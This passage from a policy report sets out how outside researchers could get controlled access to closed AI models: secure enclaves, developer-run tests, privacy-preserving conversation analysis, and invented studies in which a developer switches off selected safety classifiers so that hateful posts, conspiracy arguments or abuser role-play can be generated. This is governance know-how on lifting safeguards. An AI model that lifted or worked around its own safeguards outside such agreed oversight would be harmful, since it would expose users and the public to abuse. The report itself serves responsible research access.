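For a rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points with 500 requests and 0.6 with 5,000. A lab that sent each model 5,000 requests could usually tell a model with a rate of 4% from one with a rate of 6%, but it could not do so reliably with 500.

Of these controls, a fixed model version burdens researchers the least and helps them the most. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends clear and stable versions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let two teams check whether they had tested the same model without revealing anything about its design. If the public product also had an identifier, researchers could check whether the company had given them a different version from the public one.

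### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose hardware hides its contents even from the machine's operator. It can also produce a signed certificate of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. The developer prepares the model, and the evaluator prepares the test questions and the code that will run them.
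2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can also switch it off.
3. Both request the certificate to check what software the enclave is running.
4. Both upload their material, then review and approve the code.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2024 with the old public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once everything was set up.

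In August 2026 Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with genuinely secret material. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group. MLCommons' public benchmark, *AILuminate*, covers 12 types of hazard, including hate and self-harm, so a secret test on those subjects seems feasible.

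However, Flash-Lite is a small model from an earlier generation, and Beers and Toner expected the largest models to need much more engineering. *Attestable Audits* (2025) estimates that even a well-built system might have an overhead of about five times. Everyone also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended partly on the company they were testing.

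An enclave also prevents the developer from monitoring use, which is a serious drawback if the model inside has no safeguards. Approving the code beforehand partly makes up for this. An enclave is worth the expense when test questions must stay secret, but a lab that only needs the model to generate hateful posts has nothing to keep secret from the developer, so it doesn't need one.

### Tests that the developer runs

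Researchers can sometimes get an answer without using the model or seeing the real data. In 2023 the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, ran a pilot with the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers tested whether the site's recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion gave them mock data to develop their code with, reviewed the finished code and ran it on the real records. The results showed that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner say this avoided a long legal review because the researchers never saw the records.

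A hate speech lab could send its detectors to a developer in the same way. The developer would generate the posts with a helpful-only model, run the detectors on them and return the scores, and no hateful text would leave the company. But the lab couldn't check which posts the developer had labelled hateful, and the HateBench replication showed how much labels can affect the results. Nobody could later test a new detector on the same posts, either. The method would work best as a preliminary check. If detectors did as well on the leading model's text as on text from large open models, the lab would have little reason to ask for the posts.

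The company can still refuse to run the test. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that both companies might withhold new models even from the UK's AI Security Institute. A company that refuses access to a government institute can easily do the same to a university. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important projects, and cite a US bill that would have the National Science Foundation vet studies of social media companies.

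### Questions about real conversations

A company's records can also show how people use a chatbot, which tests of an unlocked model cannot. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without reading any of them.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software then grouped similar answers, dropped the smallest groups and gave the researchers the size and a description of each remaining group. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. Otherwise the teams were free to publish, even findings that were inconvenient for the company.

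Anthropic's staff checked every group of open-ended answers before release and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They left in most descriptions of misuse but took out those that explained how users had got round the safeguards. This would hardly affect a study of political conversations, but a researcher studying safeguard robustness would lose the most useful descriptions. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

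The method suits questions about common behaviour, such as how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. It can also show how users react to refusals. In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for hateful text, a sample of 250,000 contains 25 of them. If Claude finds all 25 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it adds about 2,500 false cases, and the share of real ones is

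25 ÷ (25 + 2,500) ≈ 1%

The researchers can't read the conversations to remove the false cases. Anthropic warns against using the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is, partly because the tool tends to describe conversations in the worst light. It recommends counting with fixed categories, including an option for conversations with nothing notable in them. Rare kinds of abuse may also be missing from the results, because the company drops groups below a minimum size and plans to raise that minimum.

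The sample left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the programming interface. Someone running an automated propaganda campaign would probably use that interface, so the study would miss them. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far to expand it.

### An invented application for 5,000 hateful posts

In this invented example, a university lab wants 5,000 hateful posts from a leading closed model to test detectors. It has already tested them on posts from downloadable models of several sizes, and the detectors did worse as the models got larger. The lab asks only for subtly hostile posts, because a small open model can generate crude abuse.

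The reviewers first ask why the lab needs so many posts. The lab wants to compare 34 identity groups, and its request works out to about 147 posts per group. If a detector catches 80% of the posts, the margin of error on that rate is about 6.5 percentage points for one group and 1.1 for the whole set. If a lab wanted only the overall rate, 1,000 posts would be enough, with a margin of 2.5 points, and the reviewers should approve only that many.

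The lab expects that 60% of its hostile requests will produce a post that its labellers accept as hateful:

5,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8,300 requests

It also needs about 5,000 harmless posts on the same groups to measure false alarms. The developer therefore sets a limit of 15,000 requests, which leaves some for a trial run.

**Approval.** The university's ethics committee checks how the lab will look after the people who read the posts. A panel from a consortium of universities decides whether the study is worth doing. The developer can object only on security grounds. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit.

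The developer provides a helpful-only model at a separate endpoint and switches off its hate speech classifier. The classifiers for weapons, hacking and sexual material involving children stay on. The model has no tools or internet access, and the agreement prohibits posts about named living people. The key expires after four weeks. Someone who stole it could get at most 15,000 answers, and the remaining classifiers would still block the most dangerous subjects.

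The posts go directly to a secure server at a larger university, where the labellers read them and the lab runs its detectors. Some commercial detectors run only on their owners' computers, so the server may send posts to those computers and nowhere else. The researchers can take out scores and tables freely, but the server's staff check any file that contains posts.

The lab publishes its requests, the scores for each identity group, the number of refusals and blocked answers, and the model version's identifier. Other researchers can apply for the posts themselves, as they can for Becker and colleagues' dataset. The developer gets 60 days' notice and keeps the version available for a year so another lab can repeat the study. Before publishing, the lab also tells platforms what their filters missed.

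### A persuasion experiment and a role-play study

The same lab might want to know how persuasively the model argues for conspiracy theories when it doesn't refuse. If it recruits 1,000 volunteers who send about five messages each, it needs about 5,000 replies, fewer than in the detector study. The risk is harder to control, though, because unvetted volunteers talk to the unlocked model directly. One of them might ignore the conspiracy theory and ask for help with something illegal.

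The lab therefore puts its own server between the volunteers and the model. The server adds the study's instructions to every message and ends each conversation after ten messages. The developer unlocks only arguments for conspiracy theories and still blocks hateful text and calls for violence. Volunteers choose their own theory, as in Costello and colleagues' experiments, but the lab excludes theories about private individuals and any that might lead someone to stop medical treatment.

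The ethics committee also has to check that the consent form warns volunteers that the AI may lie and that the developer will keep a record of the conversation. The lab removes names and account numbers before passing messages on. Afterwards an ordinary model corrects the false claims, and a month later the lab asks the volunteers about their beliefs again. It publishes the changes in belief, and other researchers can apply for the anonymised conversations. The developer must not change the model until the last volunteer has finished.

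A role-play study may need nothing unlocked, as when researchers pose as teenagers to test the public product.

If the lab wants the model to play an abuser so that trainee counsellors can practise, it should first test the role-play without trainees. Clinicians describe ten characters, and a second model plays the counsellor in 200 sessions. The ordinary model plays the abuser in half the sessions, and the helpful-only version does so in the other half. The clinicians then rate the transcripts for realism without knowing which version played the abuser. The panel approves live sessions with the helpful-only version only if that version is clearly more realistic than the ordinary model.

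In live sessions, a supervisor watches and the trainee can stop at any time. The developer unlocks threats and insults within the agreed characters but still blocks weapons, hacking and sexual role-play involving minors. If the character is an extremist recruiter instead of an abuser, a mention of explosives might trigger the weapons classifier and end the session. The clinicians can make this less likely by writing a recruiter who offers friendship and a cause and never gives instructions. The lab publishes the ratings and the character descriptions.
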